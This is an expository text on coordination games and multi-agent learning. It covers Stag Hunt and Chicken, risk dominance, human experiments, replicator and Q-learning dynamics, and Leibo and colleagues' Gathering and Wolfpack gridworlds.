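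Suppose that, as in Skyrms's Stag Hunt, a shared stag is worth 4 and hunting stag alone yields 0, but the value of a hare, θ, changes from day to day. It is above 4 on some days and below 0 on others, for example when the hare is diseased. Each hunter makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ.

1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 takes the hare, because the stag can never pay more than 4.
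2. Consider a hunter whose estimate is just under 4. The partner's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so the partner will take the hare at least about half the time. The stag is then worth at most about 4 × 1/2 = 2, and this hunter takes the hare too.
3. The same reasoning now applies to a hunter with a slightly lower estimate, and so on down, for as long as the hare is worth more than 2.
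4. The steps also run upwards from the other end. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 goes for the stag. One whose estimate is just above 0 expects the partner to do so at least about half the time, so the stag is worth at least about 2 to it. This continues up to an estimate of 2.

The two chains meet at an estimate of 2. Below it both hunters go for the stag, and above it both take the hare. Since p* in this game is θ/4, p* is 1/2 at that estimate. With Skyrms's hare, worth 3, both hunters take the hare, even though each is certain that a shared stag would be better and that the other knows it.

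MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Games* (2024) describes the solution as roughly the best response to a uniform belief. A hunter right at the boundary can't tell which side the partner is on, and so considers the partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare. The risk-dominant choice is the best response to that belief.

The result needs several assumptions. *Global Games* (Oyama, 2024) lists the technical ones, including that the uncertain quantity varies continuously and that the players' errors are independent of it. The range of possible games must also include some in which hare is better whatever the partner does and some in which stag is, because the chains of reasoning start from those games. Finally, the estimates must be private. If the hunters share one estimate, each knows what the other has seen, and both equilibria return.

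The chain of reasoning can also be very long. If the two estimates never differ by more than 0.01, each step moves the boundary by less than 0.01, so getting from 4 down to 3 takes more than a hundred steps. Few people would reason that far, and an agent that learns by trial and error does not reason about its partner at all. For games with more players or more actions, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a single outcome still survives as the noise vanishes if players want to match each other, but which one survives may depend on the exact form of the noise.

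Neither argument favours stag or hare when p* is exactly 1/2, as it is in the matrix of Leibo and colleagues.

### What people do

Risk dominance only partly predicts what people do in experiments. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight earlier studies, with 970 participants who changed partners between rounds and could not talk beforehand. In the two games where stag was risk-dominant, nearly everyone hunted stag by the eighth round. In games where p* was between 0.5 and 0.9, the eighth-round share who hunted stag ranged from 0% to 90% across games. In some sessions everyone hunted stag even though hare was risk-dominant.

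Most of those earlier games had similar thresholds, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran their own experiment with a wider range. Seventy students at Brown University played 16 Stag Hunts side by side on one screen for 15 rounds, and nobody met the same partner twice. Players always earned 90 points each if both chose stag and 60 each if both chose hare, while T and S varied. Students were paid for one randomly chosen game, at $35 per 100 points. Seven of the 16 games appear here.

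| T | S | p* | Risk-dominant action | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | Stag | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.40 | Stag | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.43 | Stag | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | Stag | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | Hare | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | Hare | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | Hare | 40% | 9% |

The lower the threshold, the more people hunted stag, and the differences between games grew with experience. But behavior did not change abruptly at 1/2. In the game with p* = 0.47, a majority ended up hunting hare. In the game with p* = 0.43, one session rose above 90% stag while another fell below 20%.

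Risk aversion doesn't explain the results. In a second version of the experiment, points were chances of winning a fixed prize, a method designed to make participants indifferent to risk, and participants behaved in much the same way. Their choices did depend on which other games they played. In the game with p* = 0.62, the share of stag choices fell to 20% among students who played all 16 games, but rose with experience to a high level among other students who played only that game.

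The row with p* = 0.80 stands out because half the students still hunted stag at the end. A wrong choice in that game lost a student little, only 5 points against a stag hunter and 20 against a hare hunter. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) had deliberately varied this loss in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, using three games with p* = 0.8, each played for 75 rounds by 64 people in eight sessions.

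Three Stag Hunt games with the same threshold and the same risk-dominant action produced very different behaviour. They differed in how much a player lost by hunting stag alone instead of joining the partner at the hare. This loss was 8 times the gain from moving from a shared hare to a shared stag in the first game, 0.8 times in the second and 0.36 times in the third. In the pooled data of Dal Bó and colleagues, 31% of participants hunted stag in the eighth round of the first game and 55% in the second. Another study also used the third game, and 71% of participants across both sets of data hunted stag in it.

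It is less clear that the loss from a wrong choice was the cause. As that loss grew, the spread of the stag hunter's possible payoffs also grew relative to the hare hunter's. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* varied the two separately. A larger loss had no effect on how often people chose each action when the relative spread was held constant, but changing the relative spread had a sharp effect when the loss was held constant.

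### Whether talking helps

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that even if only doubt keeps two hunters from the stag, promising each other to hunt it may not help. With the payoffs of Leibo and colleagues, a hare hunter gets 3 if the partner goes for the stag and 1 if the partner also hunts hare. Each hunter therefore wants the partner to go for the stag whatever it plans to do itself, and will promise to hunt stag in either case. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that an agreement on the better outcome then "conveys no information about what the players will do".

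Joseph Farrell thought that such a promise should be believed. A player who says "stag" and expects to be believed does best by keeping its word, which yields 4 instead of 3. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, describes the disagreement as being about two properties of a message. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it, and *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Farrell required only the first property, while Aumann required both.

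Aumann's objection depends on T being larger than P. In the harsher game, a hare is worth 2 whatever the partner does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by persuading its partner to hunt stag. In Bergin and Lipman's example, a hare hunter gets 6 if its partner also hunts hare but only 4 if its partner hunts stag, so it has a reason to announce its plan truthfully.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that people should sometimes believe talk, but that talk does not generally lead to efficient outcomes. According to Charness, Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would work even in Aumann's game. The experiment in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* gives Aumann some support. The effect of communication varied with the payoffs, and agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to choose a particular action. Even when messages were informative, players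 did not always reach the better equilibrium.

Seeing a partner's past actions can replace a promise. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with observed past actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. Participants used both, but seeing the partner's previous choice helped more when the payoffs gave them reason to distrust messages.

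## What simple learning rules do in the two matrices

The standard model of agents that learn only from their own payoffs is the *replicator equation*, which comes from biology and describes a population in which successful behaviour spreads.

Suppose that a share x of a large population cooperates and that its members meet at random. On average a cooperator earns $f_C = Rx + S(1-x)$ and a defector earns $f_D = Tx + P(1-x)$. The model assumes that the growth rate of the cooperators equals the gap between their payoff and the population average. The average is $x f_C + (1-x) f_D$, so the gap is $(1-x)(f_C - f_D)$. Multiplying by x gives the rate of change of the share itself:

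$$x' = x(1-x)\left[(R-T)x + (S-P)(1-x)\right].$$

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone acts alike, because there is no other action to copy. The bracketed term is the cooperators' advantage over the defectors, and cooperation spreads when it is positive.

With the payoffs of Leibo and colleagues, the bracket is 1 − 2x in Chicken and 2x − 1 in Stag Hunt. Both are zero at x = 1/2. In Chicken, doves have the advantage when they make up less than half the population, so a population that starts with 10% doves and one that starts with 90% both move to one half. In Stag Hunt, stag hunters have the advantage when they make up more than half, so a population that starts with 51% stag hunters ends up all stag, and one that starts with 49% ends up all hare.

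### Two learners instead of one population

Now let x and y be the probabilities that two separate learners cooperate. Each learner's advantage from cooperating depends on what its partner does, so the other learner's probability goes into the bracket:

$$x' = x(1-x)\left[(R-T)y + (S-P)(1-y)\right],$$
$$y' = y(1-y)\left[(R-T)x + (S-P)(1-x)\right].$$

In Chicken, the two learners still don't change their strategies if both play dove exactly half the time. But suppose one plays dove with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45. The first meets a hawk more often than a dove, so dove earns it more than hawk does, and it plays dove more often. The second meets a dove more often, so it plays hawk more often. The gap widens until one always plays dove and the other always plays hawk. If both had started at 0.55, both would have drifted back to one half. A point like this, which attracts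 from some directions and repels in others, is called a *saddle*.

Stag Hunt has a saddle at the same point as Chicken, but with the stable and unstable directions swapped. The difference between the two learners' probabilities of hunting stag, x and y, shrinks, while their average moves away from one half. With this matrix, the line x + y = 1 separates the two basins of attraction, so learners that start at 0.9 and 0.2 both end up hunting stag. With other payoffs, the border is a curve through the point where both probabilities equal the threshold p*.

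| Game | One population, or one policy in both seats | Two separate learners |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Half dove, half hawk | One hawk and one dove; whichever starts more willing to yield becomes the dove |
| Stag Hunt | All stag from above 1/2, all hare from below | Both stag if x + y starts above 1, both hare if it starts below |

The middle column applies to a single policy that plays both seats, if training credits each seat's action with that seat's own reward. In Chicken, such a policy can settle on a mixed strategy and average 2, while two separate policies split into roles and average 2.5. Training one network to save computing time may therefore give a different result from training two.

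When the shared policy is credited with both seats' rewards, it instead learns to play dove every time. If both seats play dove with probability x, each earns 3x² + 5x(1 − x) on average, which increases with x up to x = 1. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* reaches the same result for rational players who assume that an identical partner chooses as they do. With P set to zero, these players always play dove if 2R is at least T + S, and choose at random otherwise.

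### How individual learners follow the equation

A learner can follow the replicator equation without knowing the payoff table. Suppose it cooperates with probability x. Under a rule that Cross studied in 1973, it raises the probability of the action it has just taken in proportion to the payoff u, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If it cooperates, x rises by l·u·(1 − x), where l is the learning rate. If it defects, x falls by l·u·x. The average change is therefore l·x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D), which is the replicator equation multiplied by l. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, credit Börgers and Sarin with showing this connection in 1997. Each step is random, so a learner stays close to the predicted path only if l is small.

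Policy-gradient methods come close to the same equation. They set x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and move the parameter θ in the direction that raises expected payoff. The slope of the payoff with respect to θ is x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D), and a change in θ moves x by a further factor of x(1 − x). The learner therefore obeys

$$x' = x^2(1-x)^2\,(f_C - f_D).$$

It moves in the same direction as before, and with these matrices the basins are the same. But it moves far more slowly once the probability of one action is close to 1. At x = 0.01 it is about a hundred times slower than the replicator equation, so an agent that has almost stopped hunting stag takes a long time to change, even if its partner has begun to hunt stag reliably.

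Where the learners start can matter more than the average result suggests. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) ran several learning methods on a Stag Hunt 30 times each. Under one gradient method, each player's final probability of hunting stag averaged 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.49. A split of 18 runs ending at stag and 12 at hare would produce those figures, whereas the standard deviation would be small if players had mixed the two actions in every run. Fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to how often the partner has taken each action so far, averaged 0.47. An evolution strategy, which tries random variations of a policy and shifts towards the better ones, ended close to 1 in every run, so the outcome depended on the method as well as the game.

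### Exploration noise

Learners also have to try actions that currently look worse. In Boltzmann exploration, an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its estimate of the action's value and β sets how strongly it favours actions with higher estimates. Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss (2026), in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared two common methods with the noise averaged out. Actor-critic learning, a form of policy gradient that also estimates how good the agent's situation is, behaves like the pure replicator equation. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, adds what biologists call mutation, which constantly pushes the agent away from choosing any one action with certainty.

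A strong enough pull toward random choice removes the split into roles. In Chicken, two such learners settle where log(x/(1 − x)) = β(1 − 2y) and the same equation holds with x and y swapped, where x and y are their probabilities of yielding. If β is below 2, the only solution is one half each, and the learners now move toward it from every direction. If β is 4, one agent ends up yielding 98% of the time and the other 2%. In this Stag Hunt, too, agents mix when β is below 2 and coordinate when it is above 2. Two agents that keep choosing at random may therefore just be exploring too much.

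Bergerot and colleagues also varied how agents weigh good and bad outcomes in a Stag Hunt where p* is 1/2. Agents that gave extra weight to better-than-expected returns learned to play stag from starting points below 1/2, while agents that gave those returns less weight needed to start higher.

### Q-learning by hand

Q-learning departs further from replicator dynamics. In the simplest form of Q-learning, an agent without memory keeps one estimate, Q, of the expected reward for each action. After receiving reward r, it changes the estimate for the action it took by α(r − Q), where α is the learning rate. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate and explores with a small probability ε. Its behaviour therefore jumps when the two estimates cross, instead of shifting gradually.

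Suppose two agents play Stag Hunt with α = 0.5 and all estimates at zero. In the first round, one happens to hunt stag and the other hare. The first agent is still indifferent and happens to try hare next.

| Round | Actions | Rewards | First agent's Q (stag, hare) | Second agent's Q (stag, hare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stag, hare | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1.5 |
| 2 | Hare, hare | 1, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 1.25 |
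| 3 | Hare, hare | 1, 1 | 0, 0.75 | 0, 1.125 |

Both agents now prefer hare, and only exploration can change that. If each picks a random action one time in ten, each tries stag in 5% of rounds, and both try it together about once in 400 rounds. With α = 0.5, one such round raises both agents' estimates for stag to about 2, above their estimates of about 1 for hare, so both switch to stag.

With α = 0.1, a pair that hunts hare switches to stag only if both agents explore stag in the same round three times in a row, which has a one in 64 million chance of happening in any three rounds. A pair that already hunts stag can stop much more easily. If one agent explores hare three times in a row, a one in 8,000 chance, its partner's estimate for stag drops below its estimate for hare. A lower learning rate makes both outcomes last longer, but it prolongs hare hunting far more than stag hunting.

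Risk dominance can't explain this bias, because p* is 1/2 in this matrix. The bias arises because a Q-learner learns the value of stag only by hunting it. If it hunts hare while its partner hunts stag, it receives 3 instead of the 1 it would get if both hunted hare. It then raises its estimate of hare's value, even though a player who saw the partner's choice would have a reason to switch to stag.

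In Chicken, sharing one table of estimates also makes both seats switch actions together. While both play dove, exploration occasionally makes one seat play hawk against a dove, which raises the estimate for hawk towards 4. When it passes the estimate for dove, both seats switch to hawk and get 0, which lowers the estimate again. With a small ε and α = 0.1, the pair spends most of its time as two doves, with an occasional clash. A shared policy that changes gradually would settle on playing each action half the time.

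### Learners that settle for enough

Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied a different kind of learner in 2002. Theirs compares each payoff with a fixed *aspiration level*, and becomes more likely to repeat an action that paid more than this and less likely to repeat one that paid less. Izquierdo and colleagues replicated the model, which takes two steps:

1. The learner subtracts the aspiration level from its payoff and divides by the largest such difference in the game, ignoring signs. The result, the stimulus s, lies between −1 and 1.
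2. If s is positive, the probability of the chosen action moves towards 1 by a fraction l·s of the remaining distance. If s is negative, that probability shrinks by the fraction l·|s|.

Macy and Flache's most studied case was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an aspiration level of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5. The Chicken and Stag Hunt matrices above use the same four payoffs. In all three games, a player gets 3 or 4 if its partner cooperates and 0 or 1 if its partner defects. With an aspiration level of 2, both players are therefore satisfied only when both cooperate.

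Suppose two stag hunters each start with a 0.5 probability of choosing stag. If both choose stag, each gets 4, the stimulus is 1, and the probability rises to 0.75. A second joint success raises it to 0.875 and a third to 0.94. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter's probability of choosing stag falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the hare hunter's falls to 0.375. If both hunt hare, both are dissatisfied with their payoff of 1, and their probability of choosing stag rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Only joint cooperation satisfies both, so their probabilities keep changing until a chance run of joint stag hunts makes both almost certain to keep choosing stag.

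The chance that such a run starts in the first round and never ends is about 8% in Stag Hunt. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma it is about 0.8%, because the payoff for joint cooperation is 3 and each success moves the probabilities only half as far. If this doesn't happen, the pair gets further chances. Izquierdo and colleagues report a proof that, with an aspiration level in this range, the learners converge to joint cooperation with probability 1. Flache and Macy (2002) found the same kind of random walk into cooperation in the Roth–Erev model, another theory of how people learn from payoffs, and called it "stochastic collusion".

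In Chicken, this result contradicts the prediction of the replicator equation. An agent that plays dove against a hawk gets 1, which is below its aspiration level, so it becomes less likely to play dove. Its opponent is satisfied with 4 and becomes more likely to play hawk. Soon both play hawk and get 0, and each halves its probability of playing hawk. When both play dove, they are satisfied with 3 and stop trying hawk, although either would get 4 by switching to it.

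In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learners move on average towards a cooperation probability of 0.37 each. Only an unusual run of joint successes carries them away from it, and such a run depends on large learning steps. In simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues, nearly every pair with a learning rate of 0.5 was almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds, while pairs with a learning rate of 1/16 were still clustered around 0.37 after two million. The proof of eventual cooperation covers both learning rates, but has little practical value for the smaller one.

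Mistakes weaken the result further. When the simulated players carried out the wrong action once in a thousand rounds, single defections kept breaking up established cooperation. The pairs soon recovered with a learning rate of 0.5, but usually took a long time with 0.25.

The aspiration level also has to be high enough to make joint hare hunting unsatisfactory. If it is 0.5 in Stag Hunt, a payoff of 1 is satisfactory, so two hare hunters can lock in as well as two stag hunters. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated mistakes at this aspiration level in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without mistakes, about 70% of pairs that started with a 0.9 probability of cooperating locked into cooperation. With occasional mistakes, joint defection appeared to be the only outcome that lasted. One mistaken defection is enough to disrupt two cooperators, but one mistaken act of cooperation between two defectors gives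 the cooperator 0 and makes both more likely to defect.

### Making stag the lasting outcome

*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) adds an aspiration level, a slowly changing average of the learner's own past payoffs, to a rule like Cross's. A payoff at or above this level reinforces the chosen action in full. A lower payoff reinforces it much less, but never by less than a small minimum h. Each learner also picks an action at random with a small probability.

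In the simulated Stag Hunt, R = 5, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 4, so p* is 0.6 and hare is risk-dominant. Learners without aspirations rarely hunted stag together. With aspirations, the share of rounds in which both hunted stag approached 100% as the simulations grew longer. Each length was run only ten times, but Chasparis also proved that learners with aspirations spend nearly all their time at the payoff-dominant equilibrium in the limit of small steps and rare random choices, whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant.

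The payoffs show why. Without aspirations, a stag hunter who tries hare gets 3 and a hare hunter who tries stag gets 1, so trying hare receives three times the reinforcement and stag is easier to abandon. With aspirations, both payoffs fall short of what the player is used to, which is 5 for the stag hunter and 4 for the hare hunter. In the simulations, both switches received only the minimum reinforcement of 0.04, so p* no longer mattered. The remaining difference is in the move from a mismatched pair to an equilibrium, where a player gets 5 for joining a partner at the stag and 4 for joining one at the hare.

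With this method, smaller steps make the final behaviour steadier but take longer to reach it. Chasparis noted that the wait might be too long for engineering systems.

Learners with aspirations of this kind would not end up as two doves in Chicken. Chasparis proved that they reach pure-strategy equilibria in a broad class of games with positive payoffs. Chicken belongs to that class once 1 is added to every payoff, so the learners should end up as one hawk and one dove. Macy and Flache's doves stay together because they are satisfied and stop experimenting, but Chasparis's learners keep experimenting, and a dove that tries hawk against another dove gets more than it is used to.

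### Learners paired with players that do not learn

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates matches between three types of player, all of them programs. "AI" players are Q-learners that maximise average reward. "Learning Humans" are Q-learners that choose according to prospect theory, a model of human choice in which losses relative to a reference point weigh more than equal gains. "Aware Humans" know the payoff table and do not learn. An Aware Human works out the partner's best reply to each of its own actions, then picks the action with the highest payoff given those replies. Each run lasts 50,000 rounds.

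Their Stag Hunt has R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, so p* is again 1/2. When players had no memory of earlier rounds, every pair that included an Aware Human hunted stag. An Aware Human expects that if it hunts stag, its partner will too, so it hunts stag in every round. A learner paired with it finds that stag yields 3 and hare 2. Two AI players always ended up hunting hare. The bias in exploration described above would explain this, but Waldner and colleagues did not test it.

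Pairs with a Learning Human and no Aware Human came to hunt stag under two of the three ways of setting the reference point. Under the third, a Learning Human and an AI player both hunted hare, while two Learning Humans mixed stag and hare equally.

When two AI players could remember the last two rounds, they also chose each action half the time. They valued the two actions equally, and players in this study choose at random when the values differ by less than 0.1. The even mix may therefore come from this tie-breaking rule, since the replicator equation gives no reason for learners to stay there.

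In Chicken, the same memory seems to have helped. The payoffs were R = 0, S = −1, T = 1 and P = −10. In some pairs, each learner swerved about 60% of the time. If their choices had been independent, they would have crashed in 16% of rounds and averaged −1.6. Under two of the reference points, the learners' average rewards were close to 0, which suggests that they used the history to avoid crashing.

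In *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, Ioannou and Romero (2014) had simulated learners choose among whole strategies for a repeated match, such as cooperating until the partner defects. Across Chicken, Stag Hunt and two other games, pairs that settled quickly ended up cooperating, but the slowest pairs did not.

Two Aware Humans in Chicken crashed in every round. Each used a rule that treats the partner's move as a response to its own. Under that rule, swerving leads the partner to go straight and yields −1, while going straight leads the partner to swerve and yields 1. Both therefore went straight, but they were choosing at the same time, so neither could respond to the other and each received −10. Loss aversion did not cause the crashes, because the rule compares two certain payoffs and prospect theory still ranks 1 above −1. The same rule worked well against a learner, because the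 learner adapted and swerved.

Behaviour that has stopped changing is not necessarily an equilibrium. Either Aware Human could gain 9 by swerving, but they never revise their forecasts. Macy and Flache's doves are not dissatisfied enough to try hawk, although either would gain 1 by switching alone. An experimenter can detect both cases by freezing one agent and training a new partner against it. The new partner would learn to swerve against the Aware Human and to play hawk against the dove.

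## Estimating a payoff matrix from play: Gathering and Wolfpack

The simulated learners above chose between two actions, and the experimenter knew which one was "cooperate". In a gridworld, only a whole policy can be cooperative, even when one of the actions is an attack. In Gathering, an apple-collecting game that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017, agents can fire a beam that puts a rival out of play for a while. A single shot is hard to classify because it may be a miss or a random exploratory action. An agent that turns towards its rival and fires whenever the two meet is clearly aggressive, but an observer needs many steps of play to see this pattern.

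Leibo and colleagues wanted to know whether games of this kind contain the same dilemmas as matrix games. They classified trained policies as cooperative or defecting, had them play each other, and entered the average rewards in a payoff matrix.

### Defining the dilemma

Their *sequential social dilemma* has three parts: a Markov game, a set of policies that count as cooperative, and a set that count as defecting, with no policy in both. Take one policy from each set, $\pi^C$ and $\pi^D$, and a starting state *s*. The four payoffs are

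$$R(s)=V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^C}(s),\quad S(s)=V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^D}(s),\quad T(s)=V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C}(s),\quad P(s)=V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^D}(s),$$

where $V_1$ is player 1's expected discounted reward and the superscripts give player 1's policy, then player 2's. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, for at least one starting state, these payoffs satisfy the inequalities that define a dilemma in a matrix.

An experimenter fills the two sets by choosing a measure of behaviour and two thresholds. Suppose the measure is shots fired per step, and policies below 0.05 count as cooperative and those above 0.2 as defecting. A policy that fires once every ten steps then belongs to neither set. Leibo and colleagues allowed for such cases because cooperation in these games is usually a matter of degree.

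The same gridworld can therefore pass the test for a dilemma with one pair of policies and fail it with another.

### Gathering

In Gathering, two players walk around a map and collect apples worth 1 each. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits take a player out of the game for a fixed number of steps. A hit earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each player sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side.

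The two agents were independent learners, each with its own deep Q-network. A deep Q-network follows the Q-learning rule from the previous section, but it replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and includes future rewards in its predictions. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units.

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, in many versions of the game that differed in how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed away. They measured aggression as the number of shots divided by the number of steps in which both players were present. If an agent fires 20 times in a 1,000-step episode and its rival is away for 800 of those steps, its rate is 0.1. Dividing by all 1,000 steps would give 0.02.

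Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or tagged players were removed for a long time, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of fire changed later, it almost always rose.

The tagger needs two hits however long the victim is removed, and a longer absence gives it more time alone with the apples. This is consistent with the second result, that agents fought more when the absence was longer. The result sounds odd because Leibo and colleagues called the length of the absence the "conflict cost", though most of the harm falls on the victim.

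### Filling in the matrix

The procedure for turning trained agents into a payoff matrix has four steps.

1. Train pairs of agents under different conditions.
2. Label the policies. In Gathering, the cooperators came from versions with plentiful apples and short absences, and the defectors from versions with scarce apples and long absences.
3. Draw policies from the two sets, let them play an episode against each other, and record what each earns in the matching cell of the table. Repeat until the averages settle.
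4. Calculate fear, P − S, and greed, T − R, and plot the game as a point with fear on the horizontal axis and greed on the vertical.

On this plot, Chicken lies in the upper left quadrant, Stag Hunt in the lower right and the Prisoner's Dilemma in the upper right. A game in the lower left gives players neither motive to defect. A game's name depends only on the signs of its coordinates, so a small error in the averages can change the name of a game close to an axis.

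Leibo and colleagues repeated the last two steps for each combination of apple growth and length of absence. Some combinations produced no dilemma, and most of the others produced a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Why the fight over apples was not Chicken

In Gathering, yielding to an aggressive player usually paid less than fighting back, although the game looks like hawk-dove, another name for Chicken, in which yielding pays more. Leibo and colleagues explained that two aggressive players take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one is repeatedly tagged out of the game and never gets that time.

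Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose 100 apples grow in an episode, and two peaceful players collect 50 each. When a tagger meets a peaceful player, the tagger collects 85, the peaceful player collects 10, and 5 go to waste while the tagger aims. Two taggers lose more time to fighting and collect 40 each. Greed is then 85 − 50 = 35 and fear is 40 − 10 = 30, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

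In the biologists' terms, the prize V is 100 apples and the cost of a fight, C, is the 20 apples that two taggers fail to collect. Hawk-dove is a Prisoner's Dilemma when V is larger than C, and here it is far larger. The game would be Chicken only if two taggers collected fewer than 10 apples each, which means fighting wasted more than 80 of the 100.

A small change in the rules can make fighting that wasteful. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, used a related game, also called Gathering, in which apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. In the code they started from, two agents could tag each other in the same step. Agents then kept each other permanently out of play and earned nothing, so Smith and colleagues removed simultaneous tagging. With it, P in the example above would fall from 40 to 0, and the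 game would be Chicken as long as a peaceful agent still collected a few apples against one that tagged it.

Wasteful fighting does not make a game Chicken if the victim gets nothing. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) estimates a matrix for two agents in Harvest, another apple game, where agents can stun each other and apples stop growing back if all of them are picked. Cooperators don't stun, and sometimes wait for apples to grow back. The payoffs were about R = 0.3, S = −0.01, T = 0.9 and P = 0.06. Two defectors together earn only a fifth of what two cooperators do, but fear (P − S) is still positive because a stunned victim earns less than nothing (each step carries a small penalty).

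The paper classifies this game as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the payoffs are in the right order for one. But they fail the third inequality, because T + S is 0.89 and 2R is 0.6. Two agents that took turns plundering, one episode each, would average about 0.45, more than the 0.3 that two careful harvesters earn. This pair of policies therefore does not make the game a social dilemma by Leibo and colleagues' definition.

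### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, the second game of Leibo and colleagues, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf receives more when both are within the radius than a wolf that captures the prey alone. The premise is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can guard it.

The measure of defection was 2 minus the average number of wolves per capture, which equals the share of captures that a wolf made alone. If 30% of captures are solitary, the average is 1.7 and the measure is 0.3. The wolves hunted together more when the team reward was higher and when the capture radius was wider. Part of the radius effect comes from how captures are counted, because a wider radius includes more wolves that just happen to be nearby.

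The wolves cooperated in two ways. Some found each other first and then moved towards the prey together. In other cases, a wolf that found the prey waited beside it until its partner arrived.

To estimate the matrix, Leibo and colleagues took cooperators from versions with a wide radius and a large team reward, and defectors from versions with a narrow radius and a small team reward. Depending on the settings, the result was Chicken, Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma. They did not explain why the game varied, but the rules point to a possible explanation.

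Suppose two patient wolves, which wait for each other, make 10 joint captures in an episode. An impatient wolf, which never waits, makes 15 captures when paired with a patient one, and two impatient wolves make 16 between them. A lone capture is worth 1. With a narrow radius, the patient wolf is close enough to share in only 1 of its impatient partner's 15 captures, and two impatient wolves share none. With a wide radius, the patient wolf shares in 8, and two impatient wolves share 4.

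| Capture radius | Team reward to each wolf | R | S | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 | 30 | 3 | 17 | 8 | Stag Hunt |
| Narrow | 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 8 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Wide | 3 | 30 | 24 | 31 | 18 | Chicken |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the effect each setting can have. A smaller team reward makes waiting less worthwhile and creates greed. A wider radius removes fear, because a patient wolf that stays close shares in many of its partner's captures. The wider radius also gives each wolf a reason to leave the waiting to the other.

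Some later researchers kept the name Wolfpack but removed the dilemma. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) tests teamwork with a version in which a capture needs at least two hunters. A wolf that hunts alone gets nothing, so it has no safe alternative to cooperating.

### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the learners, and found that agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the reward for tagging comes only later, through apples collected while the rival is away. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 now, but with a factor of 0.9 it is worth only 0.07, too little to justify stopping to aim. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to fight, because one agent could not have collected them all.

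In the repeated games described earlier, patience favoured cooperation instead, but only because the partner punished defection.

A deep Q-network learns from a store of its recent experience. Agents with a larger store defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggested that in Gathering, more experience of the other agent helps the victim more than the attacker, because dodging improves more with practice than aiming does. They thought that in Wolfpack, more experience gives the wolves more chance to learn to coordinate.

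The larger store held a million steps, or 1,000 episodes, and the smaller one held 100 episodes. A larger store also holds older experience, from when the partner behaved differently. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, warned that such outdated experience can confuse independent learners, and they chose a different learning method for that reason. So it is hard to tell whether the agents with the larger store were better informed or just slower to adapt.

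Agents with larger networks defected more than those with smaller ones in Gathering, but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explained that larger networks were better able to learn the harder skill in each game, which was defecting in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack. An agent in Gathering can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but has to aim at a moving target to tag it. A wolf can hunt alone without paying attention to its partner, but has to coordinate with it to hunt as a pack.

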